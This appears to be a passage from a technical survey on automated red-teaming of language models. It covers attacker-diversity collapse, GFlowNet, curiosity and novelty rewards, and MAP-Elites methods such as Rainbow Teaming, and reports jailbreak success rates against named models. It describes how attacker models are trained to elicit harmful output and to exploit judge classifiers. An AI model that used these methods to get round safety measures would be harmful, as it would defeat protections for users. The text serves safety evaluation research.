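Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two published remedies that act on entropy, meaning how unpredictable the attacker's next word is. A bonus for higher entropy improved diversity slightly but was hard to tune. The other remedy kept entropy stable but didn't change the dominant strategy. An attacker can choose its words unpredictably and still tell the same kind of story every time, so the researchers think a remedy has to measure differences in strategy.

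### What the goal allows

The goal of training doesn't require collapse. Attackers usually train with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is normally the attacker as it was before reinforcement learning. The training then maximises

average reward − β · KL(p ‖ p_ref)

where p(x) is the probability that the attacker writes attack x, and p_ref(x) is the same probability for the reference model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p(x)/p_ref(x)) over the attacks that the attacker writes, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, give the best solution:

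p(x) ∝ p_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

If p* denotes this distribution, training maximises a constant minus β · KL(p ‖ p*). KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise, so the maximum is at p = p*.

Under this formula, attacks that work equally well keep their original proportions. If the reference model writes three role-plays for every attack that poses as staff, and both always succeed, the ideal attacker also writes them three to one for any β. Every attack the reference model could write keeps some probability.

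When the penalty is weak, a small difference in reward can still make even the ideal attacker look collapsed. Suppose attacks from family A succeed 80% of the time, attacks from family B succeed 60% of the time, and the reference model writes both equally often. The ideal attacker then writes A exp(0.2/β) times as often as B, where β is the weight of the penalty. B makes up 45% of the attacks when β = 1, 12% when β = 0.1, and about one in 22,000 when β = 0.02.

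Actual training can also fall short of the ideal, because the attacker learns only from attacks it writes. Suppose a group of 16 attacks contains eight from each of two equally effective families, and two attacks succeed. There is a 47% chance that both successes come from the same family, in which case all eight attacks from the other family get a negative advantage.

Such accidents would cancel out over many groups if the mix of attacks stayed the same, but each update changes the mix for the next group. A family that becomes rarer has fewer chances to recover. Once it makes up 1% of the attacker's output, 85% of groups of 16 contain no example of it. The penalty counteracts this by making the dominant attacks less likely, but its effect is weak when β is small. The same kind of drift eliminated a family from the four-exemplar prompt.

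### Sampling in proportion to reward

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, tried to train an attacker that would reach this kind of spread. They used a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, a method for training a model to produce each item with a probability proportional to its reward. Their reward for an attack x was

R(x) = s(x)^(1/β) · p_ref(x)^(1/γ)

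where s(x) is the judge's probability that the target's reply is toxic, averaged geometrically over several replies. The second factor favours natural-sounding prompts. In the main experiments β was 0.1 and γ was 1, so R(x) was s(x)¹⁰ · p_ref(x). This has the same form as the ideal solution above, with log s(x) in place of r(x). It is also far from an even spread: of two equally natural prompts, one that scores 0.9 should appear about 58 times as often as one that scores 0.6.

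The main change is in how training pursues the target. For each attack, the loss is

(log Z + log p(x) − log R(x))²

where Z is a learned estimate of the total reward of all possible attacks. The loss is zero for every attack only if p(x) = R(x)/Z. If the attacker writes a successful attack more often than its reward justifies, training makes that attack less likely. A group-relative advantage never does this to a success, so only the separate penalty can.

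The loss also works for old attacks that the current attacker would rarely write, which makes a replay buffer possible. For each training example, a coin toss decides whether the attacker writes a new attack or takes one from the buffer. In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025), the buffer rejects a new prompt if its wording or embedding is too close to a stored prompt's. When the buffer is full, it drops the lowest-quality prompt.

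That removal rule resembles FLIRT's scoring rule on a larger scale, so a high-scoring family can push out a weaker one. The check for near-duplicates slows this down, but Wang and colleagues point out that two prompts can differ greatly in wording or embedding and still be the same kind of attack. The check's cut-off is also hard to set, since a strict one rejects good attacks and a loose one admits close copies.

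Lee and colleagues added a second stage with a different memory policy. Throughout the first stage, the system saves every new prompt that passes fixed thresholds for toxicity and naturalness. It then goes back to the starting model and trains it to imitate all the saved prompts with equal weight, so a prompt that barely passes counts as much as the best one, and later prompts never replace it. The first stage took nearly 42 hours and the second took two.

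The second stage raised the success rate of the GFlowNet attacker's prompts against Gemma-2b-it, a small safety-trained model from Google, from 11.6% to 85.2%. REINFORCE, a simple form of reinforcement learning, reached 98.5%, but it wrote almost the same prompt every time. Lee and colleagues then tried both attackers' prompts on ten other models. The REINFORCE prompt worked 91% of the time on one model and never on the other nine, while the two-stage attacker's prompts worked on all ten, with success rates between 23% and 77%.

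Collapse also made the attacks less useful for training the target to refuse attacks. When the researchers trained Gemma-2b-it to refuse the REINFORCE prompts, the two-stage attacker's success rate fell only from 85.2% to 81.1%. Training on the two-stage attacker's own prompts cut it to 3.8%.

GFlowNet attackers can collapse too. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) took 1,024 prompts from each of several attackers, grouped the successful ones by embedding similarity, and counted each group as one unique attack. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, had an ASR of 91.7% and averaged 3 unique attacks over three trials. Lee and colleagues' GFlowNet method had an ASR of 93.8% and about 18 unique attacks. Kwon and colleagues' own version had an ASR of 92.6% and 134 unique attacks.

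They blame the collapse partly on the estimate of Z. If the estimate is too low, every attack in a batch appears too rare, so training makes the attacker more likely to repeat it. Their version compares attacks in pairs, so that Z cancels out, and ignores pairs with nearly equal rewards, since such small differences may be noise.

The largest relative gain in Kwon and colleagues' tests came from changing the reward. With the original reward, which multiplies by p_ref(x), the standard GFlowNet loss found 14 unique attacks. Replacing that factor with a filter that rejects only garbled text raised the number to 67. Comparing pairs raised it to 108, and ignoring near-ties raised it to 121. With neither the factor nor the filter, the attacker found no successful attacks, because it learned to write gibberish that the judge scored as mildly toxic. The attacker needs some constraint on its language,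 but tying it to a reference model also limits it to the kinds of prompt that model already tends to write.

Better sampling also doesn't ensure that the attacker reaches the harder kinds of attack. Yun and colleagues found that GFlowNet attackers with replay still concentrated on the easy ones.

### How much variety training removes

In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (November 2026), Tava measured how the narrowing that Bullwinkel and colleagues had reported develops during training. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B and the target was Phi-4-mini, both open models. In each iteration, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests. A classifier judged from the target's answer whether each attack had succeeded, and that verdict was the attacker's only reward. After every two attacker updates, the target trained to refuse attacks that had worked. Each of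 the three runs used a different random seed and had 24 attacker updates and 12 target updates.

Tava's measure is attack diversity retention (ADR), the share of the untrained attacker's variety that remains after training. The attacker writes eight attacks for each of 26 requests that it doesn't train on. For each request b, d_b is the average cosine distance between the embeddings of all pairs of valid attacks. After update u,

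ADR(u) = Σ d_b(u) / Σ d_b(0)

where both sums cover the same requests and update 0 is the untrained attacker. A value of 1 means that the attacks for each request are as spread out as before training, and 0.75 means that a quarter of the spread has gone. In the first run, the average distance fell from 0.221 to 0.143 by the last update, an ADR of 0.64.

For a final check, Tava drew fresh attacks from each trained attacker:

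| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final ADR | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| First attempts that succeeded, before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| First attempts that succeeded, final check | 85% | 58% | 77% |

These success rates are against the untrained target, so they show that the attackers became stronger as their attacks became more alike.

The loss of variety did not begin immediately. In the first run, ADR rose to 1.41 after one update and stayed above 1 through the eighth, when it was 1.08. By then the success rate on first attempts had risen from 4% to 42%, so in that run a large early gain in success came with no loss of variety. In the second run, ADR reached 1.66 after two updates, but the success rate at that check was still only 4%.

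The attackers rarely copied themselves closely. At the end of the runs, 13% to 21% of attacks were near-duplicates, by Tava's cut-off, of another attack on the same request. The mix of attack types changed more. Across the three runs, hypothetical framing, which presents the request as fiction or a thought experiment, rose from 14% of successes in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. Requests for the content in another format, such as a translation or a list, fell from 53% to 16%, and false claims of authority fell from 0.7% to almost none.

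Attacks can grow more alike within each family while several families remain, so concentration on one family doesn't explain the whole loss. In the first run, 79% of the final successes belonged to one family. The final ADR was the same in the third run, where the largest family had 32% of the successes and three others had between 17% and 30% each.

Part of the decline also comes from length, because the trained attackers wrote longer prompts, and embeddings of longer prompts tend to be closer together. When Tava compared only pairs of similar length, the final values rose to 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. The stopping point somewhat favours the finding too, because the decision to stop came after ADR had fallen clearly below 0.75 in all three runs.

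### Where the narrowing begins

The second study, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), looked for the cause. It used the same models and reward in three new runs with the same seed. One run repeated the original design, one kept the target frozen, and one halved the attacker's learning rate, which makes each update smaller.

| | Target also trains | Frozen target | Half learning rate |
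|---|---|---|---|
| ADR at iteration 12 | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| ADR at iteration 24 | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| ASR at iteration 12 | 50.0% | 61.1% | 16.3% |
| ASR at iteration 24 | 83.7% | 67.3% | 53.4% |

Tava compared six possible causes. One was the target's training, which may leave fewer working attacks as the target learns to refuse some. If this caused the narrowing, an attacker facing a frozen target should keep its variety. That attacker instead narrowed earlier and ended with nearly the same variety as the one facing a trained target. Training the target seems to have delayed the narrowing by about six iterations. Each target update was small, though, so stronger training could have a different effect.

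The attacker can start repeating itself without very large updates. The run with half the learning rate had only small updates and still lost almost 30% of its variety. Large updates may still have sped up the loss, because the frozen-target run had the largest ones at the start and narrowed first.

Tava could also rule out sampling as the cause of the repetition. Each update used at most 512 attacks, drawn at random from more than a thousand with a non-zero advantage, and the selected attacks were as varied as the full set.

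Some of the decline came from the measure itself, and adjusting for length raised the final ADR values to 0.68, 0.57 and 0.84, in the order of the table. Comparing three-word sequences showed no decline, because even at the end two attacks on the same request shared few of them. Many studies rely on that kind of measure, and an evaluator who did so here would have missed the narrowing.

That leaves two causes, which can work together. The first is that some attacks succeed more often than others. For each new attack, Tava found the most similar attack on the same request in the previous iteration. If that earlier attack had succeeded, the new one was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed. The advantage was about the same with a frozen target, and it didn't shrink after the target had trained.

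The second is that the reward reinforces this advantage. Successful attacks were less varied than attacks overall from the first update onwards. The average distance between successes was smaller than the average distance between all attacks in all 72 updates of the three earlier runs, and 70% to 93% as large in the new runs. An update that makes successes more likely therefore shifts the attacker towards a narrower set of attacks, and the next round starts from there.

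An attacker can come to start most of its attacks the same way. In the run where the target also trained, the most common four-word opening appeared in 7% to 16% of training attacks over iterations 7 to 11, and in 83% to 88% over the last four iterations. At first, attacks with this opening received positive advantages. Later, their average advantage was near zero and attacks with other openings received negative advantages, as expected from the group-relative formula when successes become common. Late in training, attacks with other openings still succeeded about half the time, but the attacker had largely abandoned them because the common opening worked slightly better.

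Lucky early finds may have contributed to the narrowing, but they can't explain all of it. In the first three updates of the earlier runs, groups with a single success supplied 45% to 66% of the positive advantage. By the last three updates, they supplied less than 8%, but the narrowing had continued.

The new runs also support the point about early gains. In the run where the target also trained, the share of requests with at least one success in eight attempts rose from 23% to 92% by iteration 8, while ADR was 1.105. Later, runs with similar success rates differed in variety. When between 40% and 50% of attacks succeeded, average ADR was 0.93 when the target also trained, 0.75 with the half learning rate and 0.68 with the frozen target. These averages come from one to four measurements each, but they suggest the half learning rate preserved variety at iteration 12 mainly because the attacker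 had made less progress.

The comparison between runs is uncertain because each arm had only one seed. The first two runs in the table had identical settings until the target's first update, after iteration 2, but their ADR values already differed by 0.16 by then. The 0.891 at iteration 12 also looks unusually high, since the three earlier runs of the same design were at 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70. The frozen-target run was 0.40 below the 0.891 run but 0.27 below the average of all four. That gap is still large, so the earlier narrowing is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

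The evidence for why the attacker narrows is weaker than the evidence that it does. Tava specified only the ADR comparisons over the first 12 iterations in advance, and all the other readings are exploratory. One classifier judged every attack, so the attacks with an advantage may be ones that it tends to overrate. One encoder also supplied every embedding. Tava didn't measure whether updates made particular attacks more likely. In the earlier runs, how over-represented a family was among successes barely predicted whether its share would grow in the next iteration.

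Above all, every run used the same reward. If rewarding only success causes the narrowing, also rewarding differences between attacks should raise ADR without lowering the success rate. Tava proposes that experiment but did not run it.

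## Does rewarding attacks for being new keep them varied?

Tava proposes rewarding attacks for differing from one another as well as for succeeding. Several earlier attackers were also rewarded for novelty, but they differ in what each new attack is compared with: everything the attacker has written so far, its last few attempts, or a fixed set of attacks from before training. That choice affects how long the reward keeps encouraging new kinds of attack.

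### Examples to avoid

The idea comes from research on evolving robot controllers. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, had simulated robots search for a way through a maze. The usual method scores a controller by how close it brings the robot to the goal. Their mazes had dead ends near the goal, and a search that follows this score can get stuck in them, because leaving a dead end means moving away from the goal for a while. Novelty search ignores the goal. It scores a controller by how much its behaviour x differs from earlier behaviours:

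ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

ρ(x) is the average distance from x to the k remembered behaviours closest to it. The memory consists of the current population and a permanent archive, which admits a behaviour only if its ρ is above a threshold. Novelty search produced successful controllers in significantly fewer trials than the goal-based method. In a second task, it evolved two-legged robots that walked further.

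FLIRT stores successful attacks as examples to copy, whereas novelty search stores past behaviours so that it can give lower scores to anything similar.

Novelty search is harder to apply to attacks than to mazes. Lehman and Stanley expect it to work best where the task limits the possible behaviours, as walls and a robot's body do. Language has few such limits, so an attacker can always write new nonsense. Lehman and Stanley also compare what the robots did rather than how their controllers were built, since many different controllers produce the same behaviour. Novelty rewards for attackers usually compare the text of the attacks, even though many different texts can carry the same attack.

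### Curiosity-driven red teaming

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, added novelty to an attacker's reward for success. Their attacker trains by reinforcement learning. For an attack x that draws the reply y, its reward is

R(y) − β · log(p(x)/p_ref(x)) − λ₀ · log p(x) + λ₁ · B₁(x) + λ₂ · B₂(x)

R(y) is the judge's estimated probability that the reply is toxic. The β term is the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. The λ₀ term is an entropy bonus, which is larger for attacks the attacker rarely writes.

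B₁ and B₂ are the novelty rewards. B₁ is the negative of the attack's Self-BLEU score against the history, so it falls when the attack reuses earlier word sequences. B₂ is the negative of the cosine similarity between the attack's embedding and those of past attacks, so it falls when the attack is close in meaning to earlier ones.

The history contains every attack the attacker has written during training, whether or not it worked. It affects the attacker model only through the reward, which is lower when the model repeats itself. Training adjusts the model's weights accordingly, but the model never reads the history.

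An entropy bonus doesn't depend on which attacks came before. An attacker could keep earning it by choosing at random among the same ten attacks, but its novelty reward would fall as those attacks filled the history. Because a novelty reward makes an attack's value depend on when the attacker writes it, training has no fixed ideal mix of attacks to settle on.

Hong and colleagues used a GPT-2 model with 137 million parameters as the attacker. In one test, it added a few words to the start of a film review so that another GPT-2 model would continue it with something toxic. Curiosity-driven training matched the success rate of plain reinforcement learning, and its attacks varied much more in wording and embeddings. It also succeeded more often than plain reinforcement learning against two models trained to follow instructions, GPT2-alpaca and Dolly-v2-7B. The researchers suggest that exploring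 helped because effective attacks were harder to find in this setting.

Simpler ways of adding variety worked less well than the novelty rewards. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 2.0 increased diversity, but not to the level the novelty rewards reached. A stronger penalty for deviating from the reference model also increased diversity, but lowered the success rate. Adding only the entropy bonus slightly increased embedding diversity and had no effect on Self-BLEU.

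Hong and colleagues also tried rewarding variety in the target's replies, which is closer to Lehman and Stanley's focus on behaviour. This produced less varied attacks than curiosity did, because an attacker can get varied replies from attacks it has already used many times. The comparison somewhat favours curiosity because it measures the variety of the attacks rather than the variety of the failures they caused.

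The hardest target was LLaMA2-7b-chat, a model that Meta had trained to avoid toxic replies. The attacker found 196 prompts whose replies the judge classed as toxic. However, the four examples in the main text look like false alarms. In one, which the judge rated 94% likely to be toxic, the model politely explains that a language model cannot become a doctor. A novelty reward leads the attacker to try unfamiliar prompts, which can trigger new mistakes by the judge as well as new failures of the target.

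### What a repeat costs as the history grows

In *DiveR-CT*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out a flaw in comparing each attack with the whole history, which they call novelty stagnation. As the history grows, one more attack hardly changes the average, so copies of an attack that differed from everything before it still earn a high reward.

Suppose the history holds 99 attacks, all from family A. Dissimilarity is 1 between families and 0 within a family. The first attack from family B has an average dissimilarity of 1. The second is compared with 99 As and one B, so its average is 0.99, and it earns almost the full novelty reward for repeating the previous attack.

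If novelty is instead the distance to the nearest remembered attack, the first B still scores 1, but the second scores 0.

More generally, if an attack has an average dissimilarity of D from a history of t attacks, an exact copy scores tD/(t + 1), which is D/(t + 1) lower. With cosine distance, D can't exceed 2, so the drop is at most 2/(t + 1). The attackers in Zhao and colleagues' main experiments each wrote 512,000 attacks, so by the end of a run, a copy would score at most 0.000004 lower than the original.

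(Hong and colleagues write the embedding reward as a sum over the history, but Zhao and colleagues, who built on their set-up, describe it as an average.)

Such a small drop in novelty can keep the attacker from trying a new family. Suppose success and novelty count equally, attacks from B succeed 80% of the time, and attacks from an untried family C would succeed 70% of the time. The first C would earn 0.7 + 1, or 1.7. With one B in the history, the next B earns 0.8 + 0.99, or 1.79. B remains the better choice until the history holds 11 Bs, when B's novelty has fallen to 99/110, or 0.9, and the next B would also earn 1.7. If the history had started with 99,000 As, the attacker would need 11,000 Bs to reach that tie.

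With the nearest-attack rule, the next B earns only 0.8, so C is immediately better. But this rule gives the same novelty to a family the attacker has tried once as to one it has tried ten thousand times. After one C, all three families have a novelty of 0, so the attacker has reason to return to whichever works best.

DiveR-CT uses the average distance to the 16 nearest remembered attacks, the same form as Lehman and Stanley's ρ. In the example, the second B scores 15/16, and the reward reaches 0 once the history holds 16 Bs. The number of repeats needed to bring the reward to 0 no longer depends on how long the attacker has been running.

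### Success as a threshold

DiveR-CT also changes how success counts. Previous attackers maximise the judge's score, so a reply that scores 0.96 is worth more than one that scores 0.83. Zhao and colleagues see little value in that difference. Their attacker maximises novelty plus the entropy bonus, minus the penalty for leaving the reference model, while keeping the judge's average score above a threshold. A second condition limits gibberish.

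Training enforces each condition with an adjustable weight. When the average score is below the threshold, the weight on success rises, and when the condition holds, the weight falls and novelty has more influence. The score therefore moves up and down during training. The researchers think these swings help because the attacker can abandon a method that works and find a different one as the score recovers.

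The weight on success in the curiosity reward and the threshold in DiveR-CT were tuned so that the attackers could be compared at similar success rates. Both the attacker and the target were small GPT-2 models.

| Attacker | ASR | Wording diversity (1 − Self-BLEU) | Average cosine distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 88.5% | 0.037 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| Curiosity | 86.8% | 0.570 | 0.360 | 0.076 |
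| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.9 | 86.9% | 0.746 | 0.378 | 0.110 |
| Curiosity | 69.2% | 0.802 | 0.363 | 0.084 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.7 | 68.6% | 0.834 | 0.391 | 0.123 |
| Curiosity | 44.4% | 0.829 | 0.355 | 0.083 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.5 | 48.5% | 0.843 | 0.402 | 0.128 |

The Vendi score estimates how many effectively different attacks a sample contains, based here on how similar their embeddings are. The published scores appear to be divided by the sample size of 1,000, so 0.110 would mean about 110 effectively different attacks.

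Either novelty reward produces much more varied attacks than plain reinforcement learning. At nearly the same success rate, curiosity increased the average cosine distance more than tenfold. Lowering the weight on success then made the curiosity attacker's wording more varied but hardly changed the variety in meaning. Its average distance stayed near 0.36 as its success rate fell from 87% to 44%. Pressure to succeed therefore doesn't seem to have limited the variety of its attacks, at least by this measure.

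It is less clear how much of DiveR-CT's advantage comes from fixing stagnation. When Zhao and colleagues kept the thresholds but compared attacks with the whole history again, the Vendi score at about 69% ASR was 0.117, against 0.123 for the full method, a difference within the standard errors. Curiosity scored 0.084 at the same success rate, so most of the gain there came from the thresholds. In another test, adding the 16-neighbour rule to curiosity raised its score from 0.083 to 0.102, at a slightly higher success rate. The rule probably helps, but stagnation looks like a smaller problem in these experiments than in the algebra.

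The attacker that compared its attacks with the whole history also had a higher average cosine distance than the full method, 0.411 against 0.391. But it was trained on almost exactly this measure, so its high score is weak evidence that its attacks were varied.

The adjustable weight also matters when the target changes. Against Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models, the curiosity attacker's success rate dropped sharply with its default weights. When successes are rare, a fixed novelty reward can make up most of the attacker's total reward. DiveR-CT had a higher success rate and more varied attacks.

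DiveR-CT may also have reached a failure category that the other two attackers missed. When Zhao and colleagues switched the judge to Llama Guard 2, which covers more kinds of harm than their original classifier, only DiveR-CT found requests related to cybersecurity. This finding comes from reading examples, not from measuring coverage against a list.

### When old attacks count as new again

A system could also avoid stagnation by discarding old attacks from its memory. If the memory holds only the last ten attacks, a repeat always changes the average noticeably. But after ten attacks from B, the memory contains none from A, so the next attack from A earns the full novelty reward even if the attacker has already written 99 of them.

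The attacker can keep earning a novelty reward without finding anything new. Suppose novelty is the distance to the nearest of the last ten attacks, and the attacker cycles through 11 families, one attack at a time. Whenever it returns to a family, its last attack from that family has just left the memory, so every attack earns the full reward. If the target has 200 families of weakness, the attacker has no novelty incentive to look for the other 189.

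FLIRT's diversity term has the same limitation. Lehman and Stanley's permanent archive guards against it by recording where the search has already been. Forgetting can still be useful when the target is also training, because an old attack may be worth retrying after the target has changed.

### Remembering the attempts at one goal

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming* (2024), Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI give the attacker a goal, such as getting the target to explain a particular crime, and several attempts at it. Each prompt to the attacker includes a short memory of its earlier attempts and whether they worked, and asks for something different. Unlike the curiosity attacker, this one can read what it is supposed to avoid.

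Every attempt after the first earns a diversity reward of 1 minus its similarity to the closest earlier attempt. Because all the attempts share a goal, their embeddings are similar even when the methods differ. To remove the goal's influence, Beutel and colleagues find the directions in which the goals in a training batch vary, subtract the part of each attack's embedding that lies along them, and treat the rest as the attack's style.

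Suppose a simplified embedding has three numbers, the first for the goal and the other two for style. Two attacks on the same goal have the embeddings (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 9/10, so the second attack earns a diversity reward of only 0.1. Removing the first number lowers the similarity to 0 and raises the reward to 1. It also prevents the attacker from earning this reward by changing goals.

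The curiosity reward is added to the reward for success, so an attack that fails can still earn a lot for being new. The diversity reward is multiplied by the reward for success instead, so a failed attack earns little. The product also includes a penalty for length, because the attacker had learned to make attacks look different by padding them with arbitrary text.

The first attempt at each goal has no predecessor, so it earns a reward for staying close to an example attack written for that goal. The examples rarely work, but they are varied and are meant to keep attacks on different goals from becoming alike.

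The main jailbreak test targeted GPT-4 Turbo, so its results are for attacks on a 2024 model. The attackers were about the size of GPT-3.5 and made ten attempts at each goal. The table gives the average and spread across three trained versions of each attacker.

| Attacker | Overall diversity | Style diversity | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot prompting, no training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.05 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.05 |
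| Curiosity | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.21 ± 0.09 | 0.69 ± 0.42 |
| Varied goals and examples, single-step training | 0.11 ± 0.01 | 0.31 ± 0.04 | 0.89 ± 0.05 |
| Multi-step | 0.15 ± 0.03 | 0.38 ± 0.14 | 0.86 ± 0.09 |
| Multi-step with style | 0.14 ± 0.02 | 0.48 ± 0.04 | 0.79 ± 0.13 |

Overall diversity is the average cosine distance between attacks, and style diversity is the same measure after removing the goal directions. The multi-step attackers recovered more of the untrained attacker's variety than the curiosity attacker did, and had higher average success rates. The curiosity attacker's success rate varied so much between versions that its average is a poor guide to how a single run would do.

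Much of the improvement in diversity came before the attacker was rewarded for avoiding its past attempts. Varied goals and examples raised overall diversity from 0.02 to 0.11, and multi-step training raised it to about 0.15. An evaluator may gain more from writing or generating a broad list of goals than from adding a novelty reward.

The attacker does not seem to have used the same ten styles for every goal, although in principle it could have, since its memory starts afresh with each goal. Beutel and colleagues compared attacks on different goals at the same attempt number, so an attacker with one fixed sequence of styles would have scored poorly. With the style reward added, the attacker had the highest style diversity of any trained attacker. However, it was trained directly on this measure, which makes the measure a less independent test.

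The attacks often missed their assigned goals. The table's success rates come from a general moderation classifier, which flags any unsafe reply. When the researchers checked whether the reply did what the goal asked, success fell to 3% for the multi-step attackers and 1% for curiosity, and was 15% for the single-step attacker with varied goals. The attackers had mostly learned to trigger the classifier regardless of the goal, so a varied list of goals did not produce an equally varied set of failures.

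The researchers also tested prompt injection, judging success only by whether the target did what the goal asked. The multi-step attacker with the style reward succeeded 35% of the time and had a style diversity of 0.62, compared with 32% and 0.56 for the single-step attacker. Both differences are smaller than the spread between versions of the single-step attacker.

Beutel and colleagues write that the curiosity attacks seemed highly diverse by their measures but were "fairly uniform to the human eye".

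### Exploring before attacking

The attackers described so far learn to succeed and to be different at the same time. *ToxiPrompt* (Lee and Lee, 2026) splits these goals into two training stages. The first stage rewards novelty and ignores whether an attack works, much as novelty search ignores the robot's goal. The attacker starts from human-written red-teaming prompts and earns a reward for text that differs from the rest of its batch in meaning and wording. A second model then paraphrases the results, and the system keeps the most novel versions.

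The second stage adds a reward for toxic replies. The target replies to each attack several times, and the most toxic reply determines the reward. Training also penalizes the attacker for moving away from what it learned in the first stage, strongly at first and less over time.

Lee and Lee choose which version of the attacker to keep using the harmonic mean of diversity D and toxicity T, 2DT/(D + T). The harmonic mean is low whenever either D or T is low. If D is 0.9 and T is 0.1, it is 0.18, while the ordinary average is 0.5.

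ToxiPrompt was compared with other attackers on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. CALM is a later variant of the curiosity method that rewards token-level novelty.

| Attacker | Self-BLEU | Toxicity | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | 0.466 | 0.158 | 0.244 |
| Two-stage GFlowNet | 0.433 | 0.568 | 0.567 |
| CALM | 0.232 | 0.610 | 0.680 |
| ToxiPrompt | 0.030 | 0.651 | 0.779 |

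The toxicity column gives scores from Perspective, an automatic toxicity classifier, not attack success rates. Three people also rated 20 of each method's most harmful responses. Their harmfulness ratings averaged 0.85 for ToxiPrompt and 0.52 for CALM.

In its first stage, ToxiPrompt judges novelty only within each batch of eight prompts, so the attacker could write the same eight every time without losing any reward. Yet its prompts had the lowest Self-BLEU in the test, meaning they were the most varied by that measure. Much of that variety may come from the thousands of different human-written prompts it starts from.

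Lee and Lee report two diversity measures, Self-BLEU and the share of two-word sequences that are unique. Both compare only wording, so they could miss the kind of narrowing that Tava found. ToxiPrompt's results are strong evidence that its attacks use different words, but they don't show how many attack families it found.

### Moving away from a fixed set

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) tests a diversity term whose memory never changes. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to attack a target for any goal described in plain language, including goals absent from its training. Without a diversity term, their best attacker succeeded 85% of the time on the kinds of goal it had trained on and 29% of the time on new kinds, compared with 34% and 21% for the untrained model. This training also made the successful attacks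 slightly less varied.

The researchers then had the untrained model write a set of reference attacks, and added a reward for low average similarity to that set. In the earlier example, this would mean keeping the 99 As in memory and never adding a B, so every B would earn the full novelty reward, however many the attacker had already written. The added reward therefore encourages the attacker to move away from its starting point, but not to keep exploring.

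In one setting, the term still worked well. The attacker succeeded slightly less often on familiar goals but more often on new ones, and its successful attacks were more varied than the untrained model's.

In another setting, the attacker's success rate on familiar goals collapsed to an extremely low level. Padmakumar and colleagues had taken the settings that worked best without the diversity term, then added the term with the same weight as the reward for success. This run also used a different target and lasted three passes through the training data instead of one, so the cause of the collapse is unclear. They suggest that more tuning might fix it, but they had no computing budget for further tests.

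Each result comes from a single run, so chance may account for some of the difference between the two settings. The researchers had expected the diversity term to make the attacks more creative, but when they read samples, they could not identify any features it had added.

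## What changes when memory keeps separate places for different kinds of attack?

A novelty reward discourages repetition, but the attacker can still stop using a whole kind of attack. An archive divided into cells reserves a place for each kind, so an attack competes only with others of its kind. Most attackers with such an archive use a version of MAP-Elites, an algorithm from evolutionary computing that Mouret and Clune described in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015).

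### One occupant per cell

The user first chooses how to score a solution and which of its features matter. For a walking robot, the score could be speed, and the features could be height and weight. Dividing each feature into ranges produces a grid, with one cell for tall, light robots, another for tall, heavy ones, and so on. The algorithm places some random solutions in the grid and then repeats these steps:

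1. Pick an occupied cell at random and take its occupant as the parent.
2. Make a copy of the parent and alter it at random.
3. Test the new solution and record its score and features.
4. Find the cell that matches those features.
5. If the cell is empty, put the new solution there. Otherwise, replace the occupant only if the new solution scores higher.

In the earlier example, attacks from family A scored 0.8, attacks from family B scored 0.6, and FLIRT's scoring rule soon removed every B. If each family has its own cell, Bs compete only with other Bs, so family B stays in the archive and supplies half of all parents. *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume* compares this to ecology, where individuals compete within a niche but species in different niches don't compete directly.

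Progress in one cell can also lead to progress in another, because a copy may land in a different cell from its parent. For example, a fast tall robot can lead to the first fast short one. Mouret and Clune call this goal switching and expect it to find better solutions than a separate search in each cell.

Some cells may stay empty. An empty cell looks the same whether no solution has that combination of features or one exists and the search failed to find it.

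### Rainbow Teaming

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) used MAP-Elites to attack language models. Its grid has 100 cells, one for each pairing of ten failure categories (risks such as fraud and self-harm) with ten rough attack families (styles such as role-play and misspellings).

MAP-Elites alters a solution and then assigns it to a cell. Because classifying a prompt's attack style is error-prone, Rainbow Teaming picks the cell first. It then draws a parent prompt at random from the archive, and the attacker model rewrites it twice, once for the cell's risk category and once for its attack style. A judge compares the target's responses to the new prompt and the cell's current prompt, and the archive keeps whichever prompt drew the more harmful response.

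The choice of destination favours cells whose current prompt is weak, whereas FLIRT's scoring rule favours strong prompts. The safety classifier Llama Guard estimates the probability F that a cell's prompt draws an unsafe response, and the cell's chance of selection is proportional to e^(−F/t), with t set to 0.1. (The published pseudocode omits the minus sign, but the text describes a preference for weak cells.) If F were 0.8 for A's cell and 0.6 for B's, B's cell would receive e², or about 7.4, times as many attempts.

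After 2,000 iterations, GPT-4 judged about 92% of the archived prompts successful against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These percentages cover only the 100 prompts left at the end, although a run generates between 32,000 and 64,000 candidates, in batches of 16 or 32 per iteration. An ASR of 92% therefore means that about 92 cells hold a working attack, which is closer to coverage than to the success rates in earlier sections.

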